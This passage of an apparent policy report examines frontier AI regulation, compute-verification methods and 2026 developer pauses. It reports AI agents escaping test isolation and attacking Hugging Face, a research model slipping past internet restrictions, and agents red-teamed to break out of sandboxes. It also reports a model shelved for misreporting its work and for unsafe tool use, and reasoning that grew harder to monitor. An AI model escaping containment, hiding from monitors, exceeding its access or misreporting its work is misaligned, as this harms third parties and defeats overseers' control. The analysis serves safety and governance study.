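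Liability also takes effect only after harm has occurred. A court can make a company pay to repair Hugging Face's servers, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. No court has yet ruled on California's claims, and a ruling may take years, by which time OpenAI will have trained several more generations of models. The threat of being sued can still make developers more careful beforehand, which is why Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation.

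### Three federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026, is the most detailed of several bills before Congress. Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft in October, and on 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation, which differ from his company's draft in important ways.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's principles |
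|---|---|---|---|
| Checks from outside | Yearly audit for large developers; a licensed verifier with continuing access for very large ones | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | Tests by the government or licensed third parties; embedded evaluators |
| What the government can stop | Development, internal use or deployment | Release or use | Training, internal use or release |
| Condition for stopping it | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | An unacceptable risk, or protections too weak for the model's capability |
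| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | An authority following a defined procedure |
| State laws | Overrides those on the same subjects | Overrides some | States may be stricter in most areas |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with a developer's size. A large developer, with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. A very large one, with at least $10 billion, must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge both whether its protections are good enough and whether it follows its own plan. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

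The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and for up to 90 more after a full one. Any renewal would require a new finding. Suppose the Secretary suspended the hypothetical developer's model for weak security, and the developer needed 26 weeks (182 days) to reach SL3. The first two orders would cover at most 135 days, so the Secretary would have to show again that the danger was imminent to extend the suspension. The developer could challenge each order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. Fines could reach $10 million a day for each violation.

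The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate protections, unless it had found the fault and recommended a repair that the developer failed to make. However, PolicyRisk (2026) reports that verifiers would be broadly immune from lawsuits over the harms they assess, so losing the licence would be the main penalty they face.

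The bill's standard for adequate protection is weaker than it sounds, because it accepts protections if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $500 billion of benefits in a year and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model would meet this standard easily, although few people would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster every year.

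The bill's reach is also a problem. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the regulator can raise this threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's June framework used 10^25. According to The Decoder, the company also proposed yearly reviews and an eventual switch to thresholds based on capability, because dangerous models will probably need less computing over time. A threshold that can only rise could then miss more and more of them.

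#### Anthropic's draft

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under the proposal, only the Commerce Department could act to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend one. The request is understandable from a company that had just lost two models for three weeks without knowing the criteria, since a judge has to hear both sides and give reasons.

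The drawback is delay, because the model would stay in use while the Department prepared its case. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets the Secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards. If the judge took two weeks, the hypothetical developer's model would perform 140 million tasks in the meantime. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused damage or deaths on the required scale. The government could still act on a foreseeable risk, but it would be asking a judge to stop a profitable product to prevent a kind of harm that had never happened.

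The draft also retreats from Anthropic's earlier positions. In June, the company wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, and said states should keep full authority to legislate unless a strong federal law existed.

#### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between progress in capability and in safety. Mynavi News gives the details. Developers would assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. They would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait itself.

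The last principle would let the authorities stop training or deployment whenever a model reached a certain capability without matching protections. This would give someone outside the company the power to enforce the if-then commitment. Officials would have to show only that the model had passed the capability threshold and that its protections didn't match, both of which are easier to establish than that a catastrophe was near.

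The comparison is slightly too favorable to Amodei's principles because they are an outline, while the other two proposals are written as law. Someone would still have to set the thresholds, and developers would have strong reasons to argue over the wording.

None of the three is close to becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws and requires audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but not by enough to override a presidential veto on their own. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

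### Too weak or too powerful

Many safety researchers think even Amodei's principles would leave the worst dangers in place. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI argues in Common Dreams (2026) that they would not stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically, because a wait of two or three months between generations still allows several generations a year. For example, a developer that waited 90 days and then worked for 30 days on each successor could complete three cycles a year.

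Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further. They think regulators can't judge models case by case, since nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Official approval could then make matters worse by reassuring people about models that nobody understands. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Even without case-by-case approval, officials would have to judge a model's capabilities to decide when it was approaching the banned level.

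Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic means it. When the company's October draft bill appeared, he called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By late November he was stressing that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it did little of what the essay recommends. Anthropic could answer this doubt by backing a bill that contains the five principles.

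The opposite worry is that a regulator would have too much power and use it badly. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, comparing federal testing to the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He expects testing to delay models while China moves ahead, and he accuses Anthropic of using fear to get rules that keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, asks who would control officials who could shut down a model. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also predicts that the incumbents, with their large legal teams, would write the rules and shut others out.

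The queue Sacks describes is a good reason not to require permission for every release. His argument applies much less to the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, under which a developer can release a model unless the government finds a reason to stop it. The size thresholds spare small companies at first but, as with SAFA, they don't stop incumbents from shaping the rules. Le Pogam's concern about the officials is easier to address. The FRONTIER Act includes time limits, written reasons and court review, which are the usual protections against officials who abuse their power.

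A government can still intervene when a law has been rejected. Fable 5 was off the market for almost three weeks under a system that was supposed to be voluntary. Opponents of regulation who worry about arbitrary power therefore have a reason to want published criteria and a right of appeal. So do people who expect catastrophe, because a government that has to improvise may act too late. The two groups will still disagree about where to set the threshold.

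### Checking another state's claims

A national law reassures other countries only if they can tell that the state enforces it. Suppose two rival states each promise not to train a model with more than 10^26 operations until their protections improve. Each wants proof that the other is keeping the promise, but neither will show the other its weights, training methods or military uses of AI. The US and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but such a channel doesn't by itself let either country verify what the other reports.

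Verification has to rely on things that are hard to hide and that reveal little sensitive information when inspected. Computing power is the best candidate, because large training runs need many specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

#### Inspections

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes 250 billion chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. The chips would draw about 40 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a site of that size, and inspectors could enter it, count the chips and seal the connections between them without looking at any data.

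Counting chips doesn't show what they compute, since the same chips could be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. A state could also spread the training run over ten sites of four megawatts each, which would be much easier to overlook, although training across distant sites is harder. Training a dangerous model also takes less computing as methods improve, so a limit that inspectors can check today may allow one in two years.

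#### Records of chip use

States can also keep accounts of how their chips are used. If a state declares 100,000 chips, it has ten million chip-days to account for over 100 days. Each data centre would report how many chip-days it used on each job. A missing 5% could hide a run of about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, roughly a sixth of the limit.

To let inspectors check its reports, the developer could save its model at regular intervals during training and give them a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved copy. A fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal the file's contents. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random. A computer in a sealed room, which both states had examined beforehand, would repeat those parts of the training and report only whether the results matched. If the reports were false for 1% of the intervals, checking 300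 intervals would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false report.

This can expose a false record of a declared run, but it can't find a run on undeclared chips. Sales records should help find such runs, though their reliability depends on buyers being honest. Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer that faces allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

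A location check can use signal delay to limit how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. But the check doesn't show who is using the chip. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, which a location check would not have detected.

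#### Hardware that attests which code it ran

Attestation builds on the secure enclaves that protect weights while a model runs. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a genuine chip produced the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program. If the program also counts its own operations and stops at a limit, signed reports from every declared chip would show that none had exceeded the limit. The other state would learn which program ran, but nothing about the weights or the training data.

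Cloud customers can already obtain such reports for individual servers. They usually trust the chipmaker and don't expect the cloud company to open the chip and extract its key. Rival states can't rely on either assumption. A government that owns the building can attack the hardware for months, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim that their chips can withstand physical attacks. Neither China nor the US would have much reason to trust keys installed by the other country's companies.

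| Method | What works today | What is missing between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Finding large sites from outside; counting chips inside | A right of entry; a way to find small or hidden sites |
| Records of chip use | Sales records and ordinary usage logs; early location checks | Logs that the owner can't falsify; repeat runs that match exactly at frontier scale |
| Attestation | Signed reports on the code in one server, for a customer who trusts the chipmaker | Chips that resist their owner; keys that both sides trust; reports covering a whole training run |

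The methods cover one another's gaps. Inspectors can count the chips at a site, records show what each chip did, and attestation can confirm the records. Without inspections, a state could submit accurate reports on half its chips and train models on the rest.

Claims about security are harder to verify than claims about computing. If one state wanted proof that the other's developers could prevent theft, the natural test would be to have its own experts try to break in, but no government would allow that. A neutral team could run the test and report only a pass or a fail, but a rival could still learn from a fail which laboratory was vulnerable. The states could agree that the team would report a failure to the laboratory's owner first, and to the other state only if the owner hadn't fixed the weakness within, say, 90 days.

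## Holding back training, internal use or release until the protections are ready

No treaty or routine licence yet specifies when a frontier developer must stop, so a developer that finds its protections too weak has to decide for itself what to do. It can delay training, restrict internal use, release a limited version, shelve the model, or proceed and accept the risk. OpenAI did all five between July and October 2026, mostly with one model, GPT-6 Astra.

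| Choice | What it prevents | What it leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay training | A more capable model existing before the protections do | Every risk from the models the developer already has | OpenAI's largest planned run, on hold until 28 August |
| Restrict internal use | Much of the harm by staff or by the model itself | Theft of the weights | Astra work that didn't meet new security rules |
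| Release a limited version | Open access to the most dangerous capability | Jailbreaks, theft, internal accidents | The public version of Astra |
| Shelve the model | Harm through customers | Theft and internal accidents, unless the developer also deletes the weights | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Proceed and accept the risk | Nothing | Whatever the protections miss | Releasing Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor |

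### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* reports that agents taking an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigators counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

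In July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called them a "fanatically devoted collective" in which some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack itself did little economic damage.

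The attack showed that keeping a model off the market does little good if the model can still act. Protections aimed at customers didn't apply because there were no customers. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on its staff's use of frontier models and on its main training runs, and had not extended it to every run that used tools. The victim announced the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why developers shouldn't rely on isolated test environments alone to contain highly capable models.

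### The August pause

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff then reviewed the work piece by piece and let each part resume once it was safe. Safety and alignment research had priority in moving to the new, more secure environments. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

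Astra had no part in the attack, but OpenAI soon had a second reason to slow down. On 6 August, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, the level at which a model could attack many well-protected systems unaided. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused all internal work on Astra except work that already met stricter security rules.

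OpenAI thus acted 25 days before it was ready to say that Astra had crossed the threshold, as the precautionary rule recommends, but it stopped only some of the work. Halting only the work with inadequate protection disrupts less work than a full halt and gives teams a reason to secure their work quickly. It also depends heavily on whoever judges which work is secure, because a mistake leaves a dangerous model running.

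OpenAI said the new security had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, without giving a sum. The one figure it published was for monitoring, which takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use when they run, though this varies a lot with the kind of work. If the invented developer had to monitor all its agents at that rate with the computers it already owns, its ten million daily tasks would fall to about 8.3 million. Anthropic's filters against weapons questions add about 1%, but they do a narrower job, and a developer that used that figure to plan its safeguards would have far too few computers.

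### The Critical finding and the limited release

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it published *Path to Astra* (2026), which declared Astra OpenAI's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in the model's training data, so it assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also saw it find unknown flaws in outside targets that are hard to attack, a browser and an operating system, and build working attacks from them.

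The run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI resumed work on them before it had told the public what the current model could do. It said that new safety and security requirements were in place by then and that it was still holding back some smaller experiments. At the time of the decision, outsiders could not compare those requirements with the danger.

The same document concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's condition for release. As evidence on misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, and a 99.5% chance with Sol. So the refusals help, but OpenAI also needed the filters and account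 reviews to back them up. It also set Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

The Michael Dukakis Institute gave OpenAI credit for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that OpenAI set the Critical threshold, designed the scale it belongs to, and did the assessment itself. This objection is stronger for the safeguards than for the capability, because a company has little to gain by exaggerating how dangerous its product is and a great deal to gain by finding the protections good enough to sell it.

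OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It went first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme, and was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A limited stage that short could have caught little beyond obvious faults. The limit on advanced cyber work was a more serious restriction, though OpenAI planned to extend that access from the first testers to other defenders.

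Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI wanted a general release because it is not "a good strategy to keep powerful models to a chosen few" (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model*, 2026). A limited version is a compromise between that aim and the danger, but it also hinders some defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI expected to block some legitimate work on repairing flaws. The monitors can also interrupt long tasks that have nothing to do with security. A ChatGPT user may then be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through another company's software stops.

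OpenAI also accepted a risk it had no remedy for, the decline in how much Astra's written reasoning reveals, and disclosed it on the day of release. Every release involves accepting some risk like this, and a developer that writes the risk down at least lets others disagree with the decision to accept it.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the release, an internal research model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used it to query an outside chatbot, which was not part of the task. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives the timing. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. An automatic stop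 that staff were counting on had failed, which caused confusion.

In August, OpenAI had said that it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The September alert may not have been in that category. Even so, OpenAI was slow to stop the activity after detecting it quickly, and only a real event or an unannounced drill would have exposed that delay. The model did little in the extra time. It asked for more information and never identified the person.

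OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, with researchers supplying code and hints. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers have since released fixed versions, so the stop also made other companies a little safer.

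OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a modest standard, because the main danger of these models is their skill at exploits that aren't trivial. OpenAI considers the protections sufficient but expects that future models may find other gaps.

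Independent evidence was also missing. Over the summer, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations still had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. thezvi quotes the Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

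OpenAI treated this as separate from the September escape, which involved other models. The decision is evidence that a newer version of a model can be less well aligned than the previous one, so a developer can't assume that one version's alignment results apply to the next, even when the versions are only weeks apart.

The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model it badly needed. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a new flagship model. OpenAI also hopes to train the same base model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6, so it lost one release but kept most of its investment. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

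### Who decides, and what lets work resume

At OpenAI, management can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In November, OpenAI added that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. It said its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which does not commit it to doing so every time.

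The people who approve a restart mostly work for the company that loses money while it waits. thezvi would let the board and members of the technical staff block a training run too, so that the power doesn't rest with a single level of management. The board committee gained a critic in September when Paul Christiano, an adviser to the US government who had worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined. Raj quotes him in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* as saying that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

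OpenAI's restarts would not do well by that standard. In each case the company decided what had to improve, judged when it had improved, and told the public afterwards. A developer can do better by writing the conditions for resuming when it stops, before anyone knows how hard they will be to meet, so that it can't quietly lower them once the delay becomes expensive. The invented developer might require its monitors to detect, and its staff to halt, each of 30 staged escapes within ten minutes, with the escapes chosen by an outside evaluator. Thirty successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 10%, at 95% confidence, so the developer would also want the isolation to hold even if the monitors or staff failed.

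A condition for resuming should also address what caused the stop. If a model escaped through a gap in the network, closing the gap is a reason to restore network access, but it is not evidence that the model has stopped looking for gaps. OpenAI's August plan covered both by strengthening isolation and requiring more evidence of aligned behaviour during training, though it did not say how much evidence would be enough.

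### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

Anthropic announced on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay on pacing, that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to improve alignment and to set up restricted computing clusters that better protect model weights from theft.

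La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and repaired more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible worry about one, had caused the delay. This is the main difference from OpenAI, which had stopped each time because something had gone wrong or a test result had alarmed it. Of the five choices, only delaying before pretraining reduces the risk of theft, because there are no weights to steal yet.

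The third measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. The rule, which Anthropic calls an experiment, is meant to keep the loop of AI improving AI from speeding up without supervision.

How much the wait slows progress depends on how long each generation takes. If work on the next generation could not begin without the new model, the 14-day wait would make a 180-day cycle about 8% longer, and it would double a cycle that AI had shortened to 14 days. The design is sensible, because the rule slows progress little now and would slow it a lot once AI had sped up development, which is the situation it is meant for. But Anthropic would also be under the most pressure to drop the rule then.

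The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical that the steps amount to much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in a stock market filing on 26 October, then presented it as leadership on safety five weeks later. It also kept releasing products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. And Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

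The filing supports Anthropic on one point, as the blogger accepts, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk. The complaint about verification is right about the general public but goes too far if it is applied to everyone, because METR's team inside Anthropic could check when training begins and what staff do with a new model in its first two weeks, and publish what it finds. If METR's reports never mention either subject, the complaint will look much stronger.

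How much Anthropic gave up is harder to judge. It has told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, and Amodei called the delays costly. He had written in October that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. Investors did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

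### Whether restraint survives competition

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause regardless of what other companies did. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause under its February 2026 policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may not make the world safer, because the least careful company sets the pace either way. The careful developer's customers would move to a rival with weaker protections, and the rival's model would soon have the same dangerous capability. The careful developer would also lose the revenue, staff and access to frontier models that it needs for safety research, and much of its influence over laws and industry standards.

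Even a conscientious developer may decide that waiting alone isn't worth it. Suppose a six-week delay would reduce the expected damage from the invented developer's model by $1 billion. The delay would cost the developer $2 billion if its rival carried on and $500 million if the rival waited too. A developer that counted all of that damage as its own loss would refuse to wait alone but would wait if its rival did too. A rival facing the same figures would reason the same way.

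Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

The clause is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If any criminal can get working attacks from a rival's model, strict filters on OpenAI's model mostly inconvenience honest customers. The clause makes much less sense for alignment and containment, because a second group of escaped agents does additional damage whatever the first group did. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also demands little if the rival has hardly any protections. If several companies adopted such a clause, all of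 them could end up with protections only slightly better than those of the least protective company.

Events since February don't entirely fit the pessimistic view. OpenAI stopped work in August and again in September, shelved a model, and gave a fifth of its monitored computing to monitoring. Anthropic dropped its promise to delay training, but delayed a training run nine months later. Both companies did this while competing for customers and investors, but the stops were short. A developer with a four-month lead can wait six weeks alone and still be about two and a half months ahead, while one that is level with its rivals would fall behind. Neither company has yet shown what it would do if safety required giving up first place for a year.

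A company that pauses at its own discretion can respond to circumstances, whereas a rigid promise may force it to stop for poor reasons. But rivals can't plan around a pause that might not happen. Shortly after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new model at the level of Opus or Mythos until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. He advised against announcing this, because an open agreement could cause legal trouble. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 six weeks later. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, OpenAI had no way of knowing beforehand whether Anthropic would hold back too.

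Amodei offers a more hopeful account, which he calls a race to the top. In his second essay, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After hearing this from a few candidates, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators fits this account, though OpenAI has so far delivered less than it promised.

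thezvi likes the recruiting story but thinks the strategy has a cost that Amodei understates. The race to the top works best for the company in the lead, so Anthropic has a reason to push capabilities forward, and this pulls its rivals forward too. If the best practice in the industry is still far from adequate, then getting everyone to adopt it is a poor return for the extra speed. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can also pull others upward from second place, though less powerfully.

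### Common standards and the case against them

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman argued that a common standard would let companies keep developing more capable models without putting cautious developers at a disadvantage when they wait. According to InfoCom, they complained that OpenAI had hurt its competitive position by pausing training and testing without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

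OpenAI also wants the standards to be international. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company argues that international standards would prevent conflicting national rules and define what counts as good evidence. The second benefit may be more useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic could both promise to stop until alignment is "good enough" and mean very different things by it.

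In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had already proposed a version of this idea. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause similar work. They all resume only after the capability has been analysed and suitable precautions are in place. If this scheme had existed in August, OpenAI's announcement about Astra could have paused comparable cyber work at Anthropic and Google. The scheme would also have given every developer a reason to look less hard for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would pause similar work across the industry. Using an outside tester would reduce that problem.

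Competition law is an obstacle to agreements between laboratories to slow down. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports warnings from lawyers that such agreements between leading laboratories may illegally restrict output. Amodei asked the US government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks none is needed. They probably have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Sharing test methods is easier to defend in court than agreeing on the date of the next model.

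A court could also order a developer to stop. Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders approve OpenAI's guardrails, arguing that OpenAI had practically asked the government to restrain it. OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry. That reply was convenient for OpenAI, but the request does have a weakness, because an order against one developer would leave all its competitors free to continue.

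Mark Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination and would leave each company responsible for its own products. ETV Bharat reported in September that, as part of his case, he pointed to Meta's delay of one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He can argue that if Meta can hold back a model on its own, other companies don't need an agreement to do the same. Companies also differ in their models and protections, so a common pause would stop those that are ready along with those that aren't.

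Others distrust the motives behind coordination. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, thinks the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead. Critics of SAFA have a similar fear. This objection is stronger against a pause, which would keep the companies in their current ranking, than against standards that newer companies can help write.

Zuckerberg's case is strongest for harms to a company's own customers, because the company then loses business, but it is weak for harms to strangers. Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed in the summer that its models had broken into another company's systems during cybersecurity tests. The affected companies had not chosen Meta's product and could not switch to a safer one. Meta can also reverse its delay whenever its competitive position requires it, as OpenAI and Anthropic can reverse theirs.

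Another objection, made by President Trump, is that slowing down would let China move ahead. Amodei shares some of this worry. He thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits while the US tries to reach an understanding with China. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when nobody knew what to do with the time, but that researchers can now learn a great deal from current models. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

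Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees mainly about how much time is necessary. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think a slowdown among American companies can't be enough. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. They would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

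Their plan gives up part of the lead before anyone knows whether China will agree, while Amodei's plan keeps the lead but may use up the available time before alignment is solved. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that both sides could start building the ability to slow down now, in case stronger evidence shows that slowing down is necessary. A developer can rehearse a shutdown, and governments can prepare to verify a limit on training, without first settling how many years the work will take.
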